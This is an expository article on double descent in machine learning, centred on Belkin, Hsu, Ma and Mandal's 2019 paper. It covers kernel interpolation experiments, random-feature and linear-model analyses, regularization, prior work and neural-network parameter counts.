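# Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal's 2019 paper on the double-descent risk curve

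## The U-shaped curve and the kernel machines that defied it

Double descent is a pattern in how a machine-learning model's prediction error changes as the model grows. Error on new data first falls, then climbs to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal introduced the term in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, published in 2019 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and argued that the pattern occurs in many kinds of model. A year earlier, Mikhail Belkin, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal of Ohio State University had run experiments on kernel machines, an older and simpler family of predictors.

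### Risk, capacity and the textbook curve

A learner gets n training examples. Each pairs an input x, a list of d numbers such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, with a label y, such as the digit in the image. Theorists usually assume that the examples come independently from one fixed probability distribution. The learner picks a predictor h from some class of functions, and a loss function measures its errors. This is squared loss, (h(x) − y)², when the label is a quantity, or zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, when the label is a class. The training risk of h is its average loss on the n examples, and the test risk is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution. The learner can compute only the training risk, so the standard recipe, empirical risk minimization, is to pick the function with the lowest training risk and rely on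 its test risk being low as well.

Some labels may be wrong or random. Even the best possible predictor (the Bayes-optimal one) cannot predict this label noise, so its test risk stays above zero. A predictor interpolates when it fits the training data exactly, including the noisy labels, so that its training risk is zero or nearly zero.

Suppose one draws many training sets and fits the model to each. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions scatter around their average across training sets. Under squared loss, the expected test risk equals the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise. A straight line fitted to points that lie along a curve has high bias and low variance. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through ten noisy points exactly, but it has high variance because its path between them changes considerably when the noise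 is redrawn.

Capacity is the richness of the function class, which Belkin, Hsu and colleagues identify with the number of parameters needed to specify a function in it. More capacity means less bias and more variance, so test risk plotted against capacity should trace a U. A modeler can aim for the lowest point, the "sweet spot", by choosing a class of the right size or by regularization, which limits how closely the function fits the training data, for example by penalizing large coefficients or stopping training early. Interpolation, which means fitting the training data exactly, lies far up the right-hand arm. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues quote a standard textbook's warning that a perfect score on the training examples is a sign of overfitting, and that such a model "will typically generalize poorly". With label noise the warning seems nearly self-evident, because a function that passes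 through wrong labels is wrong at those points and presumably near them too.

Practitioners were meanwhile training large neural networks to zero training risk and still getting accurate predictions. The 2019 proposal keeps the U and extends it to the right. The interpolation threshold is the smallest capacity at which the class can fit the training data exactly. Below it, test risk follows the textbook curve, and it peaks at the threshold. Beyond the threshold, every fitted predictor has zero training risk, yet test risk declines again as capacity grows, "typically going below the risk achieved at the sweet spot". If the second descent stopped above the sweet spot, the textbook advice would still hold. The proposed cause is that larger classes contain smoother interpolating functions, with smaller norm.

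### Kernel machines fitted to the last label

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, had already studied the far right end of that curve, since a kernel machine is the limit that models with more and more random features approach. A kernel K(x, z) scores the similarity of two inputs. They used the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ). Both equal 1 when the inputs coincide and decay with distance, faster for a smaller bandwidth σ. The Gaussian is smooth everywhere, while the Laplacian comes to a sharp point at distance zero. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

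f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x).

Each kernel of this type has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a norm that measures a function's size. For a kernel machine, the squared RKHS norm is the sum of αᵢK(xᵢ, xⱼ)αⱼ over all pairs of training points. For these kernels, smoother functions have smaller norms. Infinitely many functions in the space pass exactly through a given training set, and exactly one of them has the smallest norm. Its coefficients can be computed directly as α = K⁻¹y, where K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities among the training inputs and y is the vector of labels. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the same function under any strictly convex loss.

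Kernel machines are a good setting for studying interpolation. Belkin, Ma and Mandal distinguish regularization, which changes how a method fits the training data, from inductive bias, which is a preference among functions that fit the data equally well. The minimum-norm interpolant has a strong inductive bias but no regularization, so if it predicts well, regularization cannot be the reason.

They tested it on six real data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers), TIMIT and HINT-S (speech), and 20 Newsgroups (text). For each, they chose the bandwidth by cross-validation on a small subsample. They then fitted every machine both by running an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data) and by solving the linear system directly. On the textbook view, test error should reach its minimum early and then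 rise as training approaches the exact fit. The table compares the lowest test error at any of five checkpoints (after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 epochs) with the error of the direct solution.

| Test error, % | Gaussian, best checkpoint | Gaussian, exact fit | Laplacian, best checkpoint | Laplacian, exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.74 | 51.56 | 48.79 | 48.75 |
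| SVHN | 23.82 | 24.30 | 23.47 | 23.54 |
| TIMIT | 36.56 | 36.61 | 36.50 | 36.51 |
| HINT-S | 13.10 | 13.67 | 12.67 | 12.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 36.15 | 38.75 | 34.20 | 33.95 |

With the Laplacian kernel, early stopping lowers the test error by at most 0.07 percentage points. With the Gaussian kernel it helps somewhat more, by 2.6 points on 20 Newsgroups. These figures favor early stopping, because the experimenters used the test error to pick the best checkpoint. Both kernels misclassify about half of the CIFAR-10 images, which the experimenters had converted to grayscale. The results therefore show that interpolating raises the test error only slightly, but they are weak evidence about whether kernels are good at vision.

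Fitting every label might do no harm on these data sets simply because they contain hardly any label noise. Most MNIST digits, for example, are unambiguous. Belkin, Ma and Mandal therefore added noise. Replacing a fraction ε of the labels with random draws from k classes changes the best achievable error to ε(k − 1)/k plus (1 − ε) times the old best error. For ten digits and ε = 10%, the noise alone accounts for an error of 9%.

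With 15,000 training examples and this much noise, the Gaussian interpolant erred on 12.16% of test examples and the Laplacian on 11.41%. The one-nearest-neighbor rule, which also interpolates because it copies the label of the closest training example, erred on 21.21%. Noise adds to its error in two ways, since either the neighbor's label or the test label can be wrong. A vote among five neighbors, which no longer interpolates, erred on 13.06%, still more than either kernel.

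Some of the error above 9% is unrelated to noise. On clean labels, the Gaussian kernel had an error of 2.07% and the Laplacian 2.39%. By the formula above, classifiers of that quality would have errors of about 10.9% and 11.2% against noisy labels. Fitting well over a thousand wrong labels exactly therefore added roughly 1.3 points to the Gaussian machine's error and 0.3 to the Laplacian machine's. The Gaussian kernel did better on clean labels at every training size, but the Laplacian did better on noisy labels from 1,500 examples upward. Belkin, Ma and Mandal treat the two kernels as performing alike, which is fair at this scale, although later theory puts them in different categories.

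Synthetic data in 50 dimensions made it possible to compare the interpolants with a known optimum. In one design, two classes overlap enough that the best possible classifier errs about 15.9% of the time. The interpolants stayed within 5% of the optimum, even after more label noise was added. On MNIST with 80% of the labels randomized, their accuracy was still well above chance.

### Norms that outgrow the error bounds

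Learning theorists had a standard account of why a very rich function class need not overfit. Even in an infinite-dimensional space, the functions of small norm form a limited set, and for such functions one can prove bounds of roughly this shape:

|training risk − test risk| ≤ C₁ + C₂‖f‖^a / n^b.

The bound is informative so long as the norm stays modest while n grows. The main theorem of the 2018 paper rules that out for noisy data. Take a Gaussian kernel, inputs from a bounded region in d dimensions, and labels of +1 or −1 that the inputs do not fully determine. Then with high probability every function h in the RKHS that classifies all the training points correctly, and does so with a margin, has a norm above

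A·exp(B·n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants that depend on the margin. Having a margin means that y·h(x) exceeds some fixed t > 0 on a fixed share of the training points. Without that condition one could shrink any correct classifier toward zero and make its norm as small as one liked.

The proof gives a lower bound on the norm of any function that fits noisy labels with a margin. The functions with norm below R form a ball whose fat-shattering dimension, a measure of capacity, grows no faster than the d-th power of log R. By a classical result, training loss and expected loss are close for every function in the ball unless this dimension is comparable to n. A function that fits all the labels with a margin has zero training loss, but label noise keeps its expected loss above some positive number. For the ball to contain such a function, the ball's dimension must therefore be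 at least proportional to n, and log R at least proportional to n^(1/d).

An exponential of a power of n eventually overtakes any polynomial in n, so the right-hand side of the bound goes to infinity and the bound, while true, permits any error rate. Some bounds depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but those contain a nonzero accuracy parameter and do not cover exact interpolation. Any replacement would also need very tight constants. With ten classes and 80% of the labels randomized, the best achievable error is 72% and random guessing gives 90%. Since the training risk is zero, a useful bound on the gap between training and test risk would have to fall between those two figures.

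The theorem's bound grows slowly with n when the dimension d is high. For MNIST's 784 pixels, n^(1/d) rises only from 1.009 at a thousand examples to 1.014 at sixty thousand, and A and B are unknown, so the measured norms are better evidence at that scale. Belkin, Ma and Mandal found that 1% label noise on well-separated synthetic classes raised the norm more than tenfold while test error stayed around 1%. The minimum-norm interpolant has the smallest norm of any function that fits the labels, but that norm can still be large.

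Other researchers had found that neural networks readily fit random labels. In a further experiment, Belkin, Ma and Mandal counted the epochs their kernel machines needed to do the same. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel took 7 epochs for random labels against 4 for the true ones, and the Gaussian took 873 against 20. They write that the Laplacian needed "no more than twice" as many epochs for random labels, but their own SVHN result was 21 against 8. The increase on SVHN was still much larger for the Gaussian, which needed 1,066 epochs against 46. Because the two kernels still had similar test errors, they concluded that good prediction comes from the structure of the kernel and has little to do with how easily an optimizer reaches the fit.

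### Interpolating noise with unlimited data

The Gaussian interpolant's error was still falling as the number of noisy MNIST examples grew from 7,500 to 15,000, dropping from 13.01% to 12.16%. It would reach the noise floor with unlimited data if the method were consistent, meaning that its test risk converges to the best possible value as n grows. Consistency despite interpolating noise is usually called benign overfitting. Theory since 2018 suggests that interpolation with standard kernels is not consistent in a fixed dimension.

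Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved this for regression with the Laplacian kernel in any fixed odd dimension. With high probability, the expected squared distance between the interpolant and the true function stays above a positive constant for every bandwidth, even one chosen after seeing the data. The proof compares the bandwidth with the spacing between data points, which is about n^(−1/d) for n random points in d dimensions. If the bandwidth is at least that wide, the interpolant is smooth on the scale of the spacing, so each noisy label pulls it away from the true function throughout a ball of volume about 1/n, and the volumes of n such balls add up to a constant. If the bandwidth is much narrower, the interpolant has a narrow spike at each data point and is close to zero everywhere else, so it is far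 from the true function.

Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, removed the restriction to odd dimensions. The result covers kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space, roughly the functions with s square-integrable derivatives, for s between d/2 and 3d/4. This includes the Laplacian kernel when d exceeds 2, but not the Gaussian, whose functions are too smooth for the proof method. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, covered the Gaussian and other translation-invariant kernels, but only for training inputs on a regular grid.

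*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022, with Belkin again a coauthor) distinguishes two ways a method can fail to be consistent. Overfitting is tempered if the limiting risk is finite but above the optimum, and catastrophic if (in regression) the risk grows without limit. Which one occurs depends on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink, that is, on how steeply the kernel discounts the more wiggly components of a function. If the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−α) with α > 1, the limiting squared error is α times the noise variance. For the Laplacian kernel α is (d + 1)/d, so the excess over the optimum is the noise variance divided by d. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, and the error diverges. A fixed positive ridge penalty, which stops the machine just short of interpolating, makes the fit benign. The derivation starts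 from an approximate formula from statistical physics and is not fully rigorous, but simulations on pure-noise labels matched its predictions. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also traces the Gaussian kernel's catastrophic behavior to the rapid decay of its eigenvalues.

Dimension and the choice of error measure explain much of the apparent conflict with the 2018 experiments. Those data sets had between 100 and 1,024 input dimensions, where an excess of order 1/d would be hard to see. (The relevant dimension is that of the surface on which the data lie, which for images is probably well below the number of pixels.) Mallinar and colleagues also found that Gaussian interpolation starts to diverge at a larger sample size when the dimension is higher. Most of the headline results were classification errors, which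 depend only on whether a prediction falls on the correct side of a boundary. The two kernels' similar performance on test data therefore seems to be specific to moderate samples in high dimension. For the Gaussian kernel in fixed dimension, Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024), in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, find that no choice of bandwidth gives consistency and that with enough noise the interpolant is worse than the null predictor, which ignores the input. They also give an example of benign overfitting in which the dimension grows with the sample size n, but more slowly than any power of n.

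Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mind the spikes* that smoothness, rather than dimension, may determine whether interpolation can be consistent. They proved, for the same range of Sobolev spaces as Buchholz, that a function is inconsistent if it fits the training data more closely than the noise level warrants and has a norm within a constant factor of the minimum-norm interpolant's. Stopping slightly short of an exact fit therefore doesn't solve the problem. They then built a kernel by adding a very narrow spike to a smooth kernel. The spike fits each noisy label within a tiny neighborhood, the smooth part captures the signal, and minimum-norm interpolation becomes consistent in low fixed dimension, at the best possible rate. The kernel is contrived, but it proves that interpolation itself doesn't cause the inconsistency.

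More recent papers extend the negative results. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, measured error in norms that also penalize mistakes in a function's roughness. Once that penalty is strong enough, kernel interpolation is always inconsistent, even though properly tuned ridge regression achieves the optimal rate in the same norms. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, studied Sobolev norms built from p-th powers of derivatives for any p ≥ 1, where kernels correspond to p = 2. They showed that for smoothness orders between d/p and 1.5d/p, every interpolant whose norm is within a factor γ of the minimum keeps a positive excess risk however large the sample. Their lower bound weakens as γ grows, so it does not rule out spiky interpolants of the kind Haas and colleagues constructed.

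A preference for small norm does not by itself make it harmless to interpolate noisy data in low dimension. This does not contradict the 2019 proposal, which is that, among models that all interpolate, larger ones yield functions of smaller norm and predict better.

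## Random features, the peak and the small-norm explanation

Testing this proposal requires a family of models that starts small and grows toward a kernel machine. Belkin and colleagues used random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had introduced as a substitute for kernel machines that needs less computation.

### The random-feature experiments

The procedure draws N vectors v₁, …, v_N from a normal distribution with variance 1/σ² in each coordinate, where σ is the bandwidth of the Gaussian kernel. Each vector v defines a feature, exp(i⟨v, x⟩), which is a wave running across the input space with a random direction and frequency. The model is a weighted sum of these waves:

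h(x) = a₁ exp(i⟨v₁, x⟩) + … + a_N exp(i⟨v_N, x⟩).

The waves stay fixed once drawn, and least squares determines their weights, with a separate set for each class in a multiclass problem. When there were more features than training examples, Belkin et al. chose the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This fit approaches the Gaussian kernel machine's minimum-norm interpolant as the number of features, N, grows.

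On n = 10,000 MNIST digits, test risk followed the textbook U-shaped curve when the number of features N was small, then peaked at the interpolation threshold, N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the risk fell steeply, to below the bottom of the U, and the kernel machine beat every finite model. Practitioners had little reason to use this many features, because random features save computation only when N is far below n. Some theoretical analyses recommended N in proportion to √n log n, which is about 900 here if the constant is 1.

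Belkin et al. found the same shape on 10,000-example subsets of CIFAR-10, SVHN, TIMIT and 20 Newsgroups, again with the peak at N = 10,000. They ran each random-feature experiment once because results hardly varied between runs. They also tried random ReLU features, max(⟨v, x⟩, 0), which are zero on one side of a random plane and rise linearly on the other. These gave much the same curves on MNIST and SVHN, although the SVHN runs included a tiny ridge penalty to keep the computation stable near the threshold.

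A one-dimensional example shows the effect of using more features. Both 40 and 4,000 random ReLU features can fit ten data points exactly. With 40 features, the fitted curve swings widely between the points and its coefficient norm is about 695. With 4,000 features, the curve looks much smoother and the norm is about 159. Both norms are multiplied by √N, where N is the number of features, to make them comparable.

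The last of these experiments used synthetic data on a circle. The target was a sum of waves in which the k-th wave had a weight proportional to 1/k², and the models drew their N frequencies at random with probabilities equal to those weights. Averaged over 20 trials with n = 256, the test risk and the norm both peaked at N = 256, with or without label noise, and the risk ended below the bottom of the U. However, the design favors the small-norm explanation. The norm penalizes each frequency in inverse proportion to its probability, so the target has a norm of exactly 1, and a preference for small norm was bound to suit it.

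### Why the risk peaks and then falls

The features of the n training examples form a matrix with n rows and N columns. This matrix can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. Least squares divides the part of the labels along each direction by that direction's singular value, so a singular value near zero can produce a very large weight.

Square random matrices almost always have such directions. If the entries are independent standard normal numbers, the smallest singular value of an n-by-n matrix is around 1/√n, which is 0.01 for n = 10,000. With 10,000 rows and 40,000 columns, it is about √40,000 − √10,000 = 100. These numbers are only a guide, because the entries of a Fourier feature matrix are not independent. At N = n there is only one exact fit, so the weak directions can't be avoided. Fitting divides by the small singular values, which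 turns label noise and any signal the features can't explain into large errors on new inputs.

Once the model fits the training data exactly, adding features cannot increase the smallest coefficient norm needed for an exact fit, because the old fit is still available with zero weight on the new features. Belkin and colleagues expected the norm to be largest at the threshold and to decline after it, and their measurements agree. This agreement is weaker evidence for the small-norm explanation than it looks, because small singular values raise both the norm and the test risk. The two curves would peak at the same place even if a small norm were a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere.

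The paper's appendix gives a theoretical reason to prefer small norm. Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over a cube in d dimensions and the labels come, without noise, from a target function h* in the Gaussian kernel's RKHS. Then with high probability every function h in that space that fits the data exactly satisfies, at every point x of the cube,

|h(x) − h*(x)| < A·exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d))·(‖h*‖ + ‖h‖),

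where A and B are positive constants. The difference h − h* is zero at every training input, and a smooth function that vanishes on a dense set of points cannot stray far between them. Since h* fits the data too, the minimum-norm interpolant's norm is at most ‖h*‖, and it has the smallest bound of all.

The theorem does not account for the experiments it accompanies. As in the 2018 norm bound, MNIST's high dimension makes the sample size almost irrelevant. The quantity (n/log n)^(1/d) is about 1.009 for 10,000 examples and 1.011 for 60,000, whereas for 256 examples in one dimension it is about 46. With noisy labels, the target no longer fits the data, and the norm of an interpolant can grow about as fast as the exponential factor in the bound shrinks. The theorem also excludes the finite models on the curve. These models are finite sums of waves that do not decay, so they do not belong to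 the Gaussian kernel's function space. The bound applies only to the kernel machine at the far end of the curve.

Norms can help to rank the interpolants of one data set even if they are not comparable between data sets. The 2018 kernel experiments are therefore compatible with an explanation based on norms, although a little label noise there raised the norm more than tenfold and left the test error almost unchanged. Those experiments changed the labels, and noisier labels require a rougher function. In the 2019 experiments, the data stay the same while the class of functions grows, so a smaller norm means a smoother function through the same points.

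### A linear model with an exact formula

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, found a case where one can calculate the whole curve. The label is a linear function of D independent standard normal variables, plus noise of variance σ². The model uses p of the variables and fits their coefficients to n examples by least squares, taking the minimum-norm exact fit when p exceeds n. Let S be the sum of the squared true coefficients of the variables in the model, and U the same sum for the variables left out. The expected test risk is

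(U + σ²)·(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) for p ≤ n − 2,

S·(1 − n/p) + (U + σ²)·(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) for p ≥ n + 2,

and infinite for the three values of p in between.

The omitted variables act as extra noise, which is why U appears beside σ². The factors multiplying U and σ² measure how much small singular values increase the error. Past the threshold, the risk has another term, S·(1 − n/p), because the n examples carry information about only n of the p directions and the minimum-norm solution has no component in the others. This property is why the method was later interpreted as dimensionality reduction.

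The table shows the formula's values for n = 40, D = 100, total signal S + U = 1 and noise variance 0.04. In the middle column, the variables enter in random order. In the right-hand column, the squared coefficients fall as 1/j² and the strongest variables enter first.

| Variables used (p) | Risk, random order | Risk, strongest first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 0.13 |
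| 38 | 25.7 | 1.94 |
| 50 | 3.04 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When variables are added in random order, the full model has lower risk than any model below the threshold, but this is a weak comparison. The risk rises from the first variable, so the best model below the threshold is the one with no variables, which always predicts zero. Belkin, Hsu and Xu call this first descent degenerate. They show that the full model has lower risk than every model below the threshold whenever the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds D/(D − n − 1). That bound is about 1.7 here, and the actual ratio is 25.

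When the strongest variables enter first, the risk at the sweet spot is well below the lowest risk after the peak. The second descent is also short. The risk falls to about 0.44 near p = 53 and then rises back to 0.67. The norm of the fitted coefficients cannot increase over this range, because each larger model contains the smaller ones. So beyond p = 53, larger models fit the data exactly with a smaller norm but predict worse. A small norm helps when the signal is spread thinly over many variables, but it hurts when a few variables carry most of the signal and the exact fit spreads their weight over the rest.

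Belkin, Hsu and Xu argue that image and speech recognition resemble the random-order case, where features are plentiful but individually weak, while researchers in much of science use their knowledge of the subject to choose variables. They note that the risk is lower in the infinite-size limit than at the sweet spot in "many (but not all)" of the 2019 paper's cases. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the risk decreases toward its minimum as p grows beyond n, but they added "sometimes" to this claim in the journal version (2020).

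### From linear models to random networks

Assuming independent normal features simplifies the analysis. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) restates the Gaussian result as a well-known theorem but notes that such features often have little practical use. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues made weaker assumptions in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). They derived the risk of minimum-norm least squares in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio. They found double descent both for correlated features and for features from a random one-layer network.

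Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, studied the model closest to those in the 2019 experiments. It applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU to N random combinations of d inputs and fits the output weights by ridge regression. The number of parameters, N, can therefore vary independently of the number of inputs, whereas in a plain linear model the two are equal. They calculated the exact limiting risk as N, d and the number of training examples, n, grow together in fixed proportions.

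In Mei and Montanari's model, the peak at N = n persists even when the labels contain no noise. In the linear models, variance causes the whole peak. With random features, the bias peaks too, but Mei and Montanari limit variance to the scatter due to label noise, so their bias includes the effect of an unlucky draw of features. The noiseless peak matters for nearly noise-free data sets like MNIST.

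For any fixed ridge penalty Mei and Montanari examined, the lowest risk came with N far larger than n. Above a critical ratio of signal to noise, the best penalty in that regime shrinks to zero, so very large models that fit the data exactly are optimal. This is the strongest theoretical support for the 2019 paper's account, and it needs no special assumption about variables missing from the model. The proof requires a positive penalty while the sizes grow and only then lets it go to zero. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the minimum-norm solution has the same limit.

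Belkin, Hsu and Xu analyzed the Fourier version, which uses waves on a circle, only without noise and only for p > n. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) added noise and the case p < n. It also repaired a step in the earlier argument, which relied on every square block of the Fourier matrix being invertible; the limiting formula for p > n still holds. In the 4-by-4 matrix, for example, the block formed by rows 1 and 3 and columns 1 and 3 has four equal entries, so it has no inverse.

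Xu and colleagues report that large models have lower risk when noise is low and that small ones may have lower risk when it is high. Their formulas imply that, if the total signal is 1 and the total noise is σ², the lowest risk above the threshold is 1 − (1 − σ²)n/D. This is lower than the risk of every model below the threshold exactly when σ² is less than 1. When σ² is greater than 1, the model with no features has the lowest risk.

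### Regularization and the peak

All these peaks come from fitting with little or no penalty. A ridge penalty λ on the squared weights replaces division by a singular value s with multiplication by s/(s² + λ), which stays bounded as s approaches zero. Belkin and colleagues suggested that routine regularization had kept earlier researchers from noticing the pattern.

In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved that, with the best penalty, the expected test risk of linear regression never rises as examples are added, provided the inputs are independent and normal with equal variance. The best penalty is dσ²/‖β‖², where d is the number of inputs and β the vector of true coefficients, and it does not depend on the number of examples. The result holds because each new example adds a row to the data matrix, which cannot shrink any of its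 singular values, and every term in the formula for the tuned risk falls as the singular values grow. They also proved that, for models fitted to random projections of the inputs, expected test risk never rises with model size if each size has its best penalty.

Their formula also applies to the random-order example above if all 100 coefficients are equal in size. With a standard large-matrix approximation for the singular values, it gives tuned risks of about 0.98, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.66 at 20, 38, 50 and 100 variables. Tuning the penalty removes the peak of 25.7 but barely changes the full model's risk. In this example, the peak therefore results from poor tuning, but the largest model still has the lowest risk when every model is tuned.

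The guarantee does not cover all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case, with non-normal inputs and noise that varies from input to input, in which more data hurts even under the best ridge penalty. For normal inputs of unequal variance, they conjectured but could not prove that more data does not hurt under the best penalty. In their experiments with random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks, tuned penalties also smoothed out the curve. In *Fit without fear* (2021), Belkin accepts that exact fitting is not necessary for good prediction and that some regularization is provably better in some models.

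### Earlier sightings of the peak

The 2019 paper discussed why researchers "may have" overlooked double descent. Loog, Viering and colleagues objected in a 2020 letter to the same journal, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, that researchers had not overlooked it. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier had shown the pattern in 1989 for classifiers built by minimum-norm linear regression on artificial data. They varied the number of examples rather than the number of features, but the ratio of the two is what matters. In 1990 Manfred Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very many features, that the same method improves as soon as the ratio moves away from 1.

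The closest precedent is from 2000, when Robert Duin plotted error against the number of features on real data. Loog and colleagues compare his curves directly with the MNIST figure. Duin also tested a linear support vector machine, a classifier that seeks the widest gap between classes, and its error showed no peak. Whether the peak appears can therefore depend on the loss function as well as the size of the model.

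Loog and colleagues credited the 2019 paper with going significantly beyond minimum-norm linear fits, notably to two-layer networks and random forests. *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL*, subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon", appeared in May 2020. Belkin, Hsu and Xu later cited the work of 1989 and 1990 and acknowledged that the shape of the curve appears throughout the older literature. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) attributes the original introduction of double descent to Opper, three decades before the paper that named it.

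## Trained neural networks

A random-feature model is a neural network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are drawn at random and then kept fixed. Belkin and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to adjust every weight. Least squares no longer gives the solution for these networks, and no formula determines which of the many exact fits training will reach.

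### The 2019 experiment

The networks learned from n = 4,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each, divided into 10 classes. Each of the H hidden units has one weight per pixel plus a constant, and each of the ten outputs has one weight per hidden unit plus a constant, so the network has 785H + 10(H + 1) parameters.

Belkin et al. coded each label as ten numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for each of the others, and squared loss penalizes an error in any of them. Fitting 4,000 digits exactly therefore means satisfying 40,000 conditions, which generally requires at least 40,000 adjustable parameters. The parameter count passes 40,000 between 50 and 51 hidden units, where they observed the interpolation threshold. Similarly, a ten-class model with N random features has 10N fitted weights, so the number of weights equals the number of conditions when N equals n, the number of training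 digits.

The test risk curve had the same general shape as with random features, peaking near the threshold and then falling again. However, the training procedure also changed at the threshold.

| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Copied from a smaller trained network, with random weights for the added units | All random |
| Step size | Cut by 10% after every 500 epochs | Fixed |
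| End of training | At zero classification error, or after 6,000 epochs | After 6,000 epochs |

Small networks are hard to optimize. SGD often stops at a poor solution that depends on the starting weights, so a larger network can end up with a higher training risk than a smaller one. Copying trained weights from each network to the next larger one prevents this, but it creates a confound. A network just below the threshold has inherited the training of all the smaller ones, while a network just above it starts from new weights, so some of the drop in test risk could come from the change in initialization.

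In a control on MNIST, every network started from random weights. The results varied much more between runs and the training risk no longer fell steadily, but the peak was still visible. This control tests the effect of the starting weights, but not of the step sizes or the stopping rule. Another experiment, with copied weights, gave a similar curve on two CIFAR-10 classes (cats and dogs) with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The network results are averages of five runs.

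### A conjecture about gradient descent

Belkin and colleagues could only conjecture that small norm explains the second descent in trained neural networks. If the first layer is fixed, SGD starting from zero reaches the minimum-norm solution, as it does for kernel machines. For networks in which all the weights are trained, they cited some theory and experiments by others that suggest a similar preference for small norm, and they described their own curves as "compatible" with it. They plotted the norm for random features, but only the risks for trained networks.

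*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) tracked the Jacobian norm, which measures how sharply a network's output changes in response to small changes in its input, in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. In networks large enough to interpolate, this norm rose and fell with the test error during training. That fits an explanation based on smoothness, but as with random features, a common cause could move both quantities. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* instead emphasizes compressibility, noting that larger models in the second descent fit the data about equally well but can have shorter descriptions.

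Belkin and colleagues also gave three reasons why people training networks might have missed the peak. It occupies a narrow range of network sizes, so a coarse sweep can skip it. Below the threshold, differences between starting weights can hide it. Early stopping, which is routine, keeps the network from reaching an exact fit.

The point about starting weights has independent support. In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal (2019) separated the variance due to random starting weights from the variance due to the choice of training data. The variance due to starting weights was significant in small networks and shrank as networks above the threshold grew wider. Overall, both bias and variance fell with width, though some of the graphs show an early hump in the variance.

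### How many parameters ImageNet needs

Belkin and colleagues applied their counting rule to ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes. The rule gives about 10⁹ parameters, more than many ImageNet networks have. They concluded that the classical U-shaped curve is the better guide for such networks.

Earlier experiments contradict this estimate if interpolation means classifying every training image correctly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the Inception v3 network on ImageNet without regularization. It classified 99.53% of the training images correctly with the true labels and 95.20% with completely random ones. They had not tuned the training for random labels and thought some adjustment would probably produce a perfect fit. The network's designers, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues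 (2015), reported in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* that it has fewer than 25 million parameters, at most a fortieth of the estimate.

The rule counts the conditions for matching a thousand arbitrary numbers per image, but correct classification only requires the right output to be the largest of the thousand. A random label from a thousand classes carries about 10 bits of information, so a million labels carry about 10 million bits, or 0.4 bits per parameter for a network with 25 million parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a storage capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style language models trained on random strings. The architectures differ, but the comparison makes the ImageNet result unsurprising.

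In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured the limit directly by retraining networks on larger and larger samples until they could no longer classify every example correctly. On a synthetic set of 20 million images in ten classes, convolutional networks fitted more correctly labeled images than they had parameters, while fully connected networks did not. Both fitted far fewer images with random labels. Merging CIFAR-100's classes into fewer groups made correct labels easier to fit and random labels harder, whereas the counting rule predicts that both should become easier.

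The rule therefore works for the small network trained with squared loss in the 2019 experiment but does not apply to large classifiers. Parameter counts alone don't establish that ImageNet networks are on the classical side of the curve.

### Deep double descent

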